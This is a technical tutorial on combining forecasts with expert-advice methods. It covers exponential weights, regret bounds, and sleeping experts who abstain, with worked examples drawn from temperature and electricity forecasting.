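# Combining forecasters who sometimes abstain: sleeping experts and parameter-free weighting

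## Combining forecasts by past performance

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning that studies how to combine forecasts over repeated rounds. In each round, several forecasters predict the same quantity, a combiner (a person or program) merges their forecasts into one, and then the true value arrives. The forecasters, known as experts in the technical literature, can be human judges, physical simulations or statistical models. The combiner gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far, and does not need to know how any of them works. A variant, prediction with sleeping experts, deals with forecasters that sometimes give no forecast.

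Météo-France, the French weather service, has to combine forecasts every day. In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) combined eleven temperature forecasts at 33 stations, using data from March 2020 to September 2023. Three came straight from weather models, three were statistically corrected versions of the same models, and five were quantiles from a set of many model runs. The temperature should fall below the 10% quantile, for instance, one time in ten. All eleven forecasts were available up to 48 hours ahead, but only nine at 57, 72 and 84 hours, because there were no forecasts from the regional model AROME that far ahead.

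That gap did no harm because the group ran a separate combination for each station and each number of hours ahead, so the long-range combinations had nine members throughout. Problems arise when a forecaster comes and goes within one series, as often happens at electricity companies. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combines forecasters that specialise in winter or summer, or in working days or holidays, and make no forecasts the rest of the time.

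Often no single forecaster is best, so we can't simply find the best one and use it alone. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that no weather model, physical or neural, is consistently ahead across places, times and conditions. A plain average is the obvious alternative, but it ignores each forecaster's record. It is easiest to see how to use those records when no forecaster ever abstains.

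### Rounds, losses and regret

Number the forecasters $i = 1, \dots, N$ and the rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$. A round is one quantity to forecast, and it goes like this:

1. Each forecaster $i$ gives a forecast $x_{i,t}$.
2. The combiner picks weights $p_{i,t}$, none negative and all adding up to 1, and issues the combined forecast $\hat y_t = \sum_i p_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$.
3. The outcome $y_t$ becomes known.
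4. Each forecaster, and the combiner, takes a loss.

The loss is a numerical penalty for the distance between forecast and outcome. The squared error $(x-y)^2$ is the usual one for temperatures.

The theory below requires a convex loss, which means that the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never larger than the same weighted average of their losses. Suppose two forecasters give 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 20. Each has a squared error of 4, so their average loss is 4, but the average forecast has a loss of 0. If the outcome is 24, the losses are 36 and 4, which average 20, and the average forecast has a loss of 16. Squared error, absolute error and absolute percentage error are all convex. A loss of 0 for landing within one degree and 1 otherwise is not convex. With an outcome of 18, the same two forecasters have an average loss of 0.5, but their average forecast has a loss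 of 1.

No combiner can promise a small total loss, since all the forecasters may be hopeless. So the theory measures regret, the total loss of the combined forecast minus the total loss of a given forecaster:

$$R_T(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_{i,t}, y_t).$$

The aim is to keep regret small against every forecaster at once, and so against the best one, who is known only at the end. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the combined forecast does as well per round as the best forecaster in the long run. Regret can also be negative, since an average can outperform every forecaster it includes.

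### Exponential weights

The standard rule is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. Everyone starts with weight $1/N$. After each round the combiner multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ and rescales so that the weights again add up to 1:

$$p_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{i,t},y_t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{j,t},y_t)}}.$$

The positive number $\eta$ is the learning rate. After repeated updates, a forecaster's weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, where $L_{i,t}$ is that forecaster's total loss so far. The order of the losses does not matter. At $\eta = 0.1$, a forecaster whose total loss is 7 points lower than another's gets about twice the weight.

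This example has three forecasters over two days, with squared error and $\eta = 0.1$. The actual temperature is 20 degrees on day 1 and 18 on day 2.

| | Day 1 weight | Day 1 forecast | Day 1 loss | Day 2 weight | Day 2 forecast | Day 2 loss | Total loss | Day 3 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 19 | 1 | 0.450 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 0.543 |
| B | 0.333 | 21 | 1 | 0.450 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.402 |
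| C | 0.333 | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | 21 | 9 | 25 | 0.054 |
| Combined | | 21.33 | 1.78 | | 18.75 | 0.56 | 2.34 | |

After day 1 the multipliers are $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ for A and B and $e^{-1.6} = 0.202$ for C. Dividing each by their sum, 2.012, gives the day 2 weights. The day 2 forecast is 0.450 × 17 + 0.450 × 20 + 0.100 × 21 = 18.75. A plain average would have been 19.33, with a loss of 1.78 instead of 0.56. After two days the regret is 0.34 against A and −2.66 against B.

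The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to past performance. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the rule stays close to a plain average. When $\eta$ is very large, the rule puts nearly all the weight on the current leader, who can change after a single unlucky day.

### The guarantee and its proof

If the loss is convex and every loss lies between 0 and some number $L$, then exponential weights satisfies, for every forecaster $i$,

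$$R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{8}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove this for losses between 0 and 1, and rescaling the losses gives the general form.

The term $(\ln N)/\eta$ arises because the combiner doesn't know at the start which forecaster is best. The best forecaster begins with only $1/N$ of the weight, and the rest moves to it gradually, faster if the learning rate is higher. The term depends on $N$ only through the logarithm, so going from 11 forecasters to 22 adds just $0.69/\eta$. The term $\eta L^2 T/8$ arises because the combiner reacts to luck. It grows a little every round, and grows faster if the learning rate is higher.

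A simple game shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the forecasts are yes or no, and one of the $N$ forecasters never errs. We follow the majority and drop everyone who gets an answer wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, we drop at least half of the remaining forecasters, so it can be wrong at most $\log_2 N$ times, or three times with eight forecasters. Real forecasters all err eventually, so exponential weights shrinks the weights of forecasters who err instead of dropping them.

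The proof bounds the logarithm of the total weight before rescaling, $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, from above and below. This total starts at $W_0 = N$, and in the example it goes from 3 to 2.01 to 1.51.

From below: the total is at least as large as any one of its parts, so for every forecaster $i$

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L_{i,T} - \ln N.$$

From above: in one round, $W_t/W_{t-1}$ equals $\sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{i,t},y_t)}$, a weighted average of the multipliers. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities confined to an interval of length $L$, bounds the logarithm of such an average. Convexity then replaces the average loss by the loss of the combined forecast:

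$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta \sum_i p_{i,t}\,\ell(x_{i,t},y_t) + \frac{\eta^2 L^2}{8} \le -\eta\,\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) + \frac{\eta^2 L^2}{8}.$$

Summing this over all $T$ rounds gives an upper limit on $\ln(W_T/W_0)$ that contains the total loss of the combined forecast. Combining the two limits and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound.

### The best learning rate

One term of the bound falls as $\eta$ rises and the other grows. Setting the derivative $-(\ln N)/\eta^2 + L^2T/8$ to zero gives

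$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}, \qquad R_T(i) \le L\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

At this rate the two terms are equal. Regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Take eleven forecasters and 1,250 days (about three and a half years), roughly the size of one of the French series, and suppose no forecast is ever off by more than 10 degrees, so that $L = 100$. Then $\eta^*$ is about 0.0012 and the bound is about 3,870, or 3.1 squared degrees per day. The best single forecaster in that study had a root mean squared error of 1.37 degrees, which is about 1.9 squared degrees per day, so the bound would allow the combined forecast to have more than twice the best forecaster's squared error. In the study, exponential weights with a learning rate that adjusts to the losses as they come in had a root mean squared error of 1.27 degrees,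 lower than the best forecaster's. Pfitzner and colleagues warn that the theoretically best rate may be too cautious when nobody is trying to make the forecasts fail.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) showed that for yes/no outcomes and absolute error, no method can improve on a regret of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, even by a constant factor, once $N$ and $T$ are large. Squared error allows a regret of order $\ln N$, which does not grow with the number of rounds.

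The rate $\eta^*$ depends on $T$ and $L$, and a forecasting office rarely knows either in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, a rate that falls over time, $\eta_t = \sqrt{8(\ln N)/t}$, removes the need to know $T$ but roughly doubles the bound. Restarting the rule in periods of doubling length also works, but multiplies the bound by about 3.4.

### No model of the outcomes

The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. Hoeffding's lemma concerns random quantities, but the only one here is the loss of a forecaster picked in an imaginary random draw, with the combiner's weights as the probabilities. The weather does not have to be random, stable or similar to last year's. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and every set of forecasts, including ones that an opponent chooses after watching the combiner's past behaviour. *Playing games with the exponentially weighted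 forecaster* (Koehler, 2026) uses this property to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, the central result on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain how the bound can hold with the example of a person who hears several forecasters' chances of rain each morning and then has to give a single chance of their own. If the rain follows no pattern, the person can do no better than guess, but neither can the forecasters, so the person's regret is small. The hard sequences are those with a pattern that one forecaster has spotted. The combiner then has to notice quickly who is doing well, and the bound limits the extra loss before it does.

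However, the guarantee is only relative to the forecasters being combined. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every forecaster misses a cold spell, the combined forecast misses it too. The guarantee also protects against an opponent, which a weather service doesn't need because forecasts don't affect the weather.

The idea comes from the 1950s, when James Hannan and David Blackwell studied repeated games. Around 1990, Volodya Vovk, and separately Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, turned it into a theory of combining forecasters. Early results showed that the ratio of the combiner's loss to the best forecaster's loss approaches 1. *How to Use Expert Advice* gave what its authors believed were the first precise bounds on the difference between the two losses, which is called regret.

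### What goes wrong when a forecast is missing

A forecaster is awake in a round if it gives a forecast and asleep if it does not. (*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) treats a different problem, in which the combiner itself may decline to forecast and incur a loss for doing so.) It is easy to leave a sleeping forecaster out of that day's average by rescaling the weights of those who are awake. The hard part comes afterwards, when the rule needs a loss for every forecaster. If C is asleep on day 2 in the table, what loss should it get?

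Scoring an abstention as zero loss would treat it as a perfect forecast. C's weight would rise from 0.100 to 0.124 even though C made no forecast, and a forecaster that always abstained would end up with nearly all the weight.

Giving C the average loss of A and B, 2.5, leaves its weight at 0.099, which seems fairer, but only because A and B had similar losses. Suppose instead that one awake forecaster is good, with a loss of 1, and the other is useless, with a loss of 25 and hardly any weight. The average is 13, so a sleeping forecaster that is just as good as the first sees its weight fall by 70% relative to the first's, solely because the other forecast badly. Averaging also helps a bad forecaster, which gets an average loss for every round it skips.

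Filling in C's past average loss for day 2 is no better. It would add another 16 to C's loss and cut its weight to 0.028, whether day 2 was easy or hard to forecast. A forecaster that makes predictions only in difficult conditions, such as cold spells, has a high average loss because of those conditions.

The proof also fails if sleepers keep their weight unchanged, because the total weight $W_t$ then shrinks only through the forecasters who are awake. When they hold a tenth of the weight, the upper bound on $\ln(W_T/W_0)$ includes only a tenth of the combined forecast's loss, and the argument no longer limits the rest. The definition of regret fails too, because it would compare a total over 1,000 rounds with a total over the 50 that a forecaster chose to answer. Regret has to count only the rounds in which the forecaster was awake, and the sleeper's missing loss has to be replaced with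 one that neither rewards nor punishes it. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, do the latter by assigning the sleeper the loss of the combined forecast.

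## Choosing a fair comparison when forecasters miss rounds

Here are the losses of three forecasters over four rounds. Later sections use the same table.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average when awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | asleep | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | asleep | asleep | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A forecaster's average loss over its awake rounds depends on both how good the forecaster is and how hard those rounds were. A's average loss is half of B's, but A slept through round 3, the hardest of the four, and over the three rounds that both forecast, each has a total loss of 0.3. C has the same average as B, but over rounds 3 and 4 C's total loss is 0.4 and B's is 0.5.

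Comparing forecasters only on shared rounds removes that confusion, but it doesn't give a consistent ranking. A ties with B, and A ties with C (they share only round 4, with 0.1 each), yet C beats B. Ordinary regret can't compare all three either, because only B was there for all four rounds. The literature offers several replacements for "the best forecaster" as a benchmark, and they differ in the guarantees they allow and in how hard they are to compete with.

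### Awake-round regret

Write $E_t$ for the set of forecasters awake in round $t$. Awake-round regret compares the combined forecast with forecaster $i$ over the rounds in which $i$ was awake, and ignores the rest:

$$R_T(i) = \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t}, y_t)\big].$$

For a forecaster that never sleeps, this is ordinary regret. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) uses this definition to find one predictor that does well on each of several overlapping groups, treating each group as the rounds when a forecaster is awake.

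Suppose the combiner gives equal weight to whoever is awake. The table lists losses but not forecasts, so take the combiner's loss to be the average loss of those awake, which is the most it can be when the loss is convex. That gives 0.15, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.067, or 0.717 in total. The awake-round regrets are then:

| Compared with | Rounds that count | Combiner's loss | Forecaster's loss | Awake-round regret |
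|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 0.317 | 0.3 | 0.017 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.717 | 0.8 | −0.083 |
| C | 3, 4 | 0.467 | 0.4 | 0.067 |

Efficient methods can keep this regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ against every forecaster at once, even if an opponent chooses both the losses and the absences, so it is the natural target for a forecasting office. Low regret protects the combiner but doesn't rank the forecasters, so it doesn't show whether someone who answers only easy questions has any skill.

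It can also fail to penalize a bad choice. Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022), in *One Arrow, Two Kills*, give an example with three forecasters whose losses never change: X always has a loss of 1, Y of 2 and Z of 3. X and Y are awake for the first 100 rounds, and Y and Z for the next 100. A combiner that follows X and then Z has zero regret against both, because it copied them whenever they were awake. It also has zero regret against Y, because its total loss is 100 lower than Y's in the first half and 100 higher in the second. Yet it followed Z for the last 100 rounds while Y, a better forecaster, was awake.

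Requiring small regret over every stretch of rounds (interval regret) would rule out this combiner, but not if the two line-ups alternated at random, because its gains and losses against Y would then cancel within every long stretch.

### Regret against a fixed mixture

*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) instead compares the combiner with a fixed set of weights $u_1, \dots, u_N$ that add up to 1, because there may be no expert who is awake in every round. In each round, the mixture uses only the weights of the experts who are awake, divided by their sum $u(E_t) = \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i$.

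There are two ways to score such a mixture. One takes the average of the awake forecasters' losses:

$$\bar\ell_t(u) = \frac{1}{u(E_t)} \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\, \ell(x_{i,t}, y_t).$$

The other takes the loss of their average forecast:

$$\hat\ell_t(u) = \ell\Big(\frac{1}{u(E_t)} \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\, x_{i,t},\; y_t\Big).$$

For a convex loss, the loss of the average forecast, $\hat\ell_t(u)$, is never larger than the average loss, $\bar\ell_t(u)$, so keeping up with the average forecast is the harder goal. Suppose the losses in round 1 are absolute errors, and A was 0.1 too high while B was 0.2 too low. With two thirds of the weight on A and one third on B, the average loss is 0.133, but the average forecast is exactly right. If the outcomes can only be 0 or 1 and the loss is the absolute error, all forecasts lie on the same side of the outcome, so their errors cannot cancel and the two losses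 are equal.

On the four-round table, a mixture with half its weight on A and half on C has average losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.6. No mixture has a lower total. Putting weight $u_B$ on B lowers the loss by $0.1\,u_B$ in round 4, but raises it by at least that much in round 1 and also raises it in round 3. The equal-weight combiner has a total loss of 0.717, so its regret against the best mixture is 0.117.

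The guarantee that Freund and colleagues proved is not quite about that number. For the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome), their method satisfies, for every mixture $u$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(E_t)\,\big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \bar\ell_t(u)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the prior weight of forecaster $i$. The factor $u(E_t)$ makes each round count in proportion to how much of the mixture was awake. If 90% of the mixture's weight was asleep, the round counts for a tenth.

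The factor makes the left side equal $\sum_i u_i R_T(i)$, the average of the awake-round regrets under the weights $u$. For the half-A, half-C mixture, the factors are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The equal-weight combiner's weighted regret is 0.042, the average of its 0.017 against A and 0.067 against C. So a bound on awake-round regret against every forecaster also gives the weighted guarantee against every mixture, as long as the mixture's score is its average loss. Conversely, if a mixture puts all its weight on forecaster $i$, the factor is 1 when $i$ is awake and 0 when $i$ is asleep, so the weighted regret is the awake-round regret against $i$. With equal prior weights, the bound in that case is $\ln N$.

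When the factor is the same in every round, we can divide it out. For example, suppose four of twelve forecasters each cover a different season, and a mixture puts a quarter of its weight on each of those four. Exactly one of them is awake on any day, so the factor is always 1/4. The right side is $\ln 3$, so the combiner's total loss exceeds that of the four specialists taking turns by at most $4 \ln 3$, about 4.4, over any number of years. When the factor varies, the guarantee is weak in exactly those rounds where few of the mixture's forecasters are awake.

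Pfitzner and colleagues use both awake-round regret and the weighted mixture regret for their temperature forecasts.

### Regret against the best ranking

Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, start from a thought experiment. If we knew how good each forecaster was on average, we would put them in order and always follow the highest one awake. They remark that people seem to choose a beer in a similar way when the shop doesn't stock every brand. So they compare the combiner with the best fixed ranking. If $\sigma(E_t)$ is the highest-ranked forecaster awake in round $t$, the regret is

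$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\hat y_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_{\sigma} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_{\sigma(E_t),t},\, y_t).$$

Every round counts fully here, whoever is asleep. Three forecasters have six possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | A: 0.1 | A: 0.1 | C: 0.3 | A: 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | A: 0.1 | A: 0.1 | C: 0.3 | C: 0.1 | 0.6 |
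| C, B, A | B: 0.2 | B: 0.1 | C: 0.3 | C: 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, B, C | A: 0.1 | A: 0.1 | B: 0.5 | A: 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | B: 0.2 | B: 0.1 | B: 0.5 | B: 0 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | B: 0.2 | B: 0.1 | B: 0.5 | B: 0 | 0.8 |

The best total is 0.6, the same as for the best mixture. Part of the reason is that a mixture can approximate any ranking. We give the top forecaster weight 1, the next a tiny weight $\varepsilon$, the next $\varepsilon^2$, and so on, then rescale. The highest-ranked forecaster awake then has nearly all the awake weight.

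In the other direction, Bergam, Özcan and Hsu (2022), in *Second-Order Bounds for Sleeping Experts*, turn any mixture into a random ranking. Draw the top forecaster with probabilities $u_i$, draw the second from those left in proportion to their weights, and so on. In any round, the chance that forecaster $i$ comes out highest among those awake is exactly $u_i/u(E_t)$. The mixture's total average loss is therefore an average over rankings, and at least one ranking does no worse. The table confirms it for equal weights, which make all six rankings equally likely: their totals average 0.717, the equal-weight combiner's loss. (A mixture that scores by its average forecast can do better than every ranking, because errors cancel.)

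The best ranking and the best mixture by average loss are therefore the same opponent, and the difference lies in the factor $u(E_t)$. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the 1997 guarantee becomes very weak for the extreme mixture that imitates a ranking, because the guarantee gives almost no weight to rounds in which the top-ranked forecaster sleeps. For the ranking A, C, B, the factor in round 3 is about $\varepsilon$, even though following C instead of B in that round lowers the loss by 0.2.

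Following the best ranking never leaves positive regret to any forecaster over the rounds when that forecaster is awake. If it did, moving that forecaster to the top would lower the ranking's total loss, since nothing changes in the rounds it sleeps through. But a combiner can match the best ranking's total loss without following that ranking, and still do badly against one forecaster. Gaillard and colleagues also make this point, but their printed example follows a best ranking throughout, so it can't show this.

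In this example, the rounds cycle through four pairs of forecasters, and the winner of each pair has a loss of 0 while the loser has a loss of 1. P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P, and S beats P. Every ranking gets at least one of the first three pairs wrong, so the best ranking has a loss of 1 per cycle. A combiner that picks the winner in the first three pairs and follows P in the fourth also has a loss of 1 per cycle, so its ranking regret is zero even though it loses to S every time S is awake.

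### Why the ranking goal is hard

One method does compete with the best ranking in all circumstances. It treats each ranking as a forecaster that never sleeps and runs exponential weights over all of them. With $N$ forecasters there are $N!$ rankings, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T N \ln N}$, which Kleinberg and colleagues show to be the best possible up to a constant factor. For eleven forecasters, the bound is only $\sqrt{\ln 11!/\ln 11} \approx 2.7$ times the one for ordinary regret. However, the method needs a weight for every ranking, which means 40 million weights for eleven forecasters and more than $10^{18}$ for twenty.

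Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, give strong evidence that no fast method can achieve the ranking goal when an opponent controls both absences and losses. Such a method would also solve a learning problem that has had no known fast method for decades. To illustrate the argument, suppose each round is an email to be filtered. For every feature an email might have, such as the word "prize", one forecaster is awake when the feature is present and another when it is absent. All of these forecasters predict "spam". One further forecaster is always awake and predicts "not spam". A wrong forecast has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0.

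A ranking's forecast is "spam" if any forecaster ranked above the "not spam" forecaster is awake, and "not spam" otherwise. So each ranking works as an "or" rule, such as "spam if the email mentions a prize or has no sender's name", and every "or" rule matches some ranking. A fast method that competes with the best ranking would therefore forecast about as well as the best "or" rule, even on emails that no such rule sorts perfectly.

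Researchers already knew that this ability would yield a fast way to learn rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and not d) or …" from random examples. Leslie Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and it was still open when Kanade and Steinke wrote. The best method they knew of took time that grew faster than any power of the number of features. The construction depends on the absences carrying information about the outcome. This may also be true of real forecasters, who may stay silent because conditions are unusual.

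Finding the best ranking is hard even after all the losses are known. Bergam and colleagues compare rounds with two forecasters awake, one with a loss of 0 and the other with 1, to matches between players. The best ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest results, and finding it is known to be NP-hard. Sorting forecasters by record can produce a very bad ranking. In one of their examples, the third forecaster has no loss in the two rounds it shares with the first, which has a loss of 2 in those rounds. But the third has a loss of 100 in the round when the first is asleep, so the best ranking puts it last.

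There are ways to settle for less:

- If at most two or three forecasters are ever awake together, the combiner can run a separate set of weights for each possible line-up. This is fast, but every line-up has to learn from scratch.
- *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) gives fast methods with approximate guarantees, and proves that fully matching the best ranking stays hard even if exactly one awake forecaster has zero loss in every round.

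Zhang (2025), in *Rank-Induced PL Mirror Descent*, claims a fast method with small ranking regret under arbitrary losses and absences. Such a method would also solve Valiant's problem, and the proof applies an inequality for convex functions to a function that is not convex, so the result is unreliable.

Awake-round regret avoids this difficulty because one weight per forecaster is enough. Minimizing it becomes hard only when there are too many options to list, such as all the routes through a road network. For several problems of this kind, *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Kale, Lee and Pál, 2015) shows that a fast method for awake-round regret would also solve Valiant's problem, even when losses and absences are random.

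### When losses or absences are random

The ranking goal becomes manageable if chance, not an opponent, decides either the losses or the absences.

Suppose each forecaster's losses come independently from a fixed distribution, while the absences can follow any pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm follows the awake forecaster with the lowest average loss so far, counting only the rounds when that forecaster was awake. This average was misleading in the four-round table, but it works here because no round is harder than another, so a forecaster can't improve its average by choosing when to sleep. The regret is at most the sum of $32/\Delta$ over neighbours in the ranking, however many rounds there are, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their average losses on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant 32 makes this bound large. With three forecasters and gaps of 0.1, it is 640, which isn't useful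 until there are thousands of rounds.

When the losses are arbitrary but a fixed random process decides who is awake, *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* (Kanade, McMahan and Bryan, 2009) gave the first fast method. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, the same order as when every forecaster is always awake. But the result assumes that the combiner later learns what the sleeping forecasters' losses would have been, and absent forecasters rarely report what they would have predicted.

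*Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (Neu and Valko, 2014) drops that assumption and fills each gap with the forecaster's most recent observed loss. If a forecaster is awake one day in four, each observed loss is counted four times on average, which makes up for the missing days. The estimated total loss is therefore right on average, provided that absences are unrelated to how hard the day is. If a forecaster sleeps on the difficult days, the copied losses are too low.

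When the losses of sleeping forecasters are hidden, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or about 3.3 for eleven forecasters. Neu and Valko show with a simple example that no method can avoid this in general. In their example, the forecasters are split into fixed pairs, and one random pair is awake in each round. Each pair is then a separate problem, and nothing learned about one pair helps with another. If every forecaster is awake at least half the time, the factor drops from $\sqrt{N}$ to $\sqrt{2}$.

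### Sleeping bandits and a stricter regret

In the "sleeping bandit" problem, the combiner must pick one awake option per round and sees only that option's loss, as when a shop recommends one product from those in stock. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, achieve awake-round regret of order $\sqrt{T A \ln N}$, where $A$ is the largest number of options awake at once. They also prove that no method with the best possible regret over $T$ rounds can guarantee, for every option, regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds that option is awake. Such a method may therefore give no useful guarantee for an option that is seldom available. This limit does not apply to combining forecasts, because the combiner sees the loss of every awake forecaster.

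Gaillard and colleagues work in the same setting and propose a regret that covers the weakness of the awake-round kind. For each pair of forecasters $i$ and $j$, it counts the rounds in which the combiner followed $i$ while $j$ was awake, and asks how much following $j$ instead would have saved:

$$R_T(i \to j) = \sum_{t:\; k_t = i,\; j \in E_t} \big[\ell_{i,t} - \ell_{j,t}\big],$$

where $k_t$ is the forecaster followed in round $t$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ is forecaster $i$'s loss. They call it sleeping internal regret. In the example with X, Y and Z, the regret for having followed Z instead of Y is 100, because the good rounds with X no longer count towards the same total.

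Summing these internal regrets over all $i$ gives the awake-round regret against $j$, so if they are small, awake-round regret is small too, whatever the losses and absences. If the losses are random, small internal regrets also keep ranking regret small, even when an opponent chooses the absences. Their method achieves an expected internal regret of order $\sqrt{T N \ln N}$ for every pair, without assumptions about losses or absences. When losses are arbitrary and absences are random, their experiments suggest that small internal regret still leads to small ranking regret, but they could not prove it.

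## Making a weighting rule accept abstentions

Exponential weights needs a loss for every forecaster in every round, and a sleeping forecaster doesn't have one. Two rules are standard for handling this. The filling rule gives each sleeping forecaster a forecast, so that an ordinary weighting rule can run as if everyone were awake. The specialist rule leaves the sleeping forecasters' weights unchanged and updates only the others. Both rules keep regret small against every forecaster at once, counting only the rounds in which that forecaster is awake.

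The problem goes back to Avrim Blum, who let forecasters abstain in a 1997 journal article on calendar scheduling. According to Freund and colleagues, Blum's guarantee covered yes/no predictions and assumed that in every round at least one awake forecaster is one that never makes a mistake. Weather models don't meet that condition, and neither rule below needs it.

### The filling rule

Suppose that each sleeper's forecast is whatever the combined forecast turns out to be. This looks circular, because the combined forecast is an average that includes the sleepers. But it is just an equation with one unknown. If $p(E_t)$ is the total weight of the forecasters awake in round $t$, then

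$$\hat y_t = \sum_{i \in E_t} p_{i,t}\,x_{i,t} + \big(1 - p(E_t)\big)\,\hat y_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} p_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}}{p(E_t)}.$$

If a sleeping forecaster is assigned the combined forecast, that forecast must be the weighted average of the forecasts from those awake. On day 2 of the temperature example, A and B had weights of 0.450 each and C had 0.100. If C sleeps while A forecasts 17 and B forecasts 20, the combined forecast is 18.5. Assigning 18.5 to C and taking the weighted average of all three gives 18.5 again.

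Mourtada and Maillard (2017) call this the abstention trick in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* and credit the idea to Chernov and Vovk (2009), *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*.

The filled-in forecasts also give the right regret. Let $\tilde x_{i,t}$ be forecaster $i$'s own forecast when awake and the combined forecast when asleep. In a round where $i$ sleeps, $i$ and the combiner have the same loss, so the round adds nothing to the difference between them:

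$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell(\tilde x_{i,t}, y_t)\big] = \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t}, y_t)\big].$$

The left side is ordinary regret with every forecaster present, and the right side is awake-round regret, so a method's bound on ordinary regret also bounds its awake-round regret. For exponential weights with a convex loss between 0 and $L$, that bound is $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta L^2 T/8$, as before.

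*MetaCURL* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to control systems whose behaviour changes over time. It starts new copies of a learning program in every round and treats each copy as a forecaster that slept until its starting round. After the system changes, the weight can move to copies trained only on the new behaviour.

Squared error allows a much better bound because it is exp-concave. This means that $e^{-\eta \ell}$ is a concave function of the forecast when $\eta$ is at most $1/(2D^2)$, where $D$ is the largest possible error. The term that grows with $T$ then disappears, and Mourtada and Maillard's bound is $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}$, where $\pi_i$ is forecaster $i$'s prior weight. With eleven equally weighted forecasters and errors of at most 10 degrees, this gives $200 \ln 11$, or about 480 squared degrees, over any number of days, compared with 3,870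 over 1,250 days under the general bound.

### Weighting by regret

In practice, nobody has to write down the filled-in forecasts. Under the filling rule, a forecaster's total loss consists of its own losses when awake and the combiner's losses when asleep. That equals the combiner's total loss $\hat L_t$ minus the awake-round regret $R_t(i)$. Exponential weights makes the weight proportional to $e^{-\eta(\hat L_t - R_t(i))}$, and the factor $e^{-\eta \hat L_t}$ cancels because it is the same for everyone. For the forecasters awake in the next round, this leaves

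$$p_{i,t+1} = \frac{e^{\eta R_t(i)}}{\sum_{k \in E_{t+1}} e^{\eta R_t(k)}}.$$

This is the regret-weighted exponential rule that Devaine and colleagues applied to electricity demand. Before rescaling, a forecaster's weight rises when it beats the combined forecast, falls when it does worse, and does not change when it sleeps. Chernov and Vovk derived the same update from a game in which each forecaster has its own loss function, which assigns zero loss to both the forecaster and the combiner when the forecaster sleeps.

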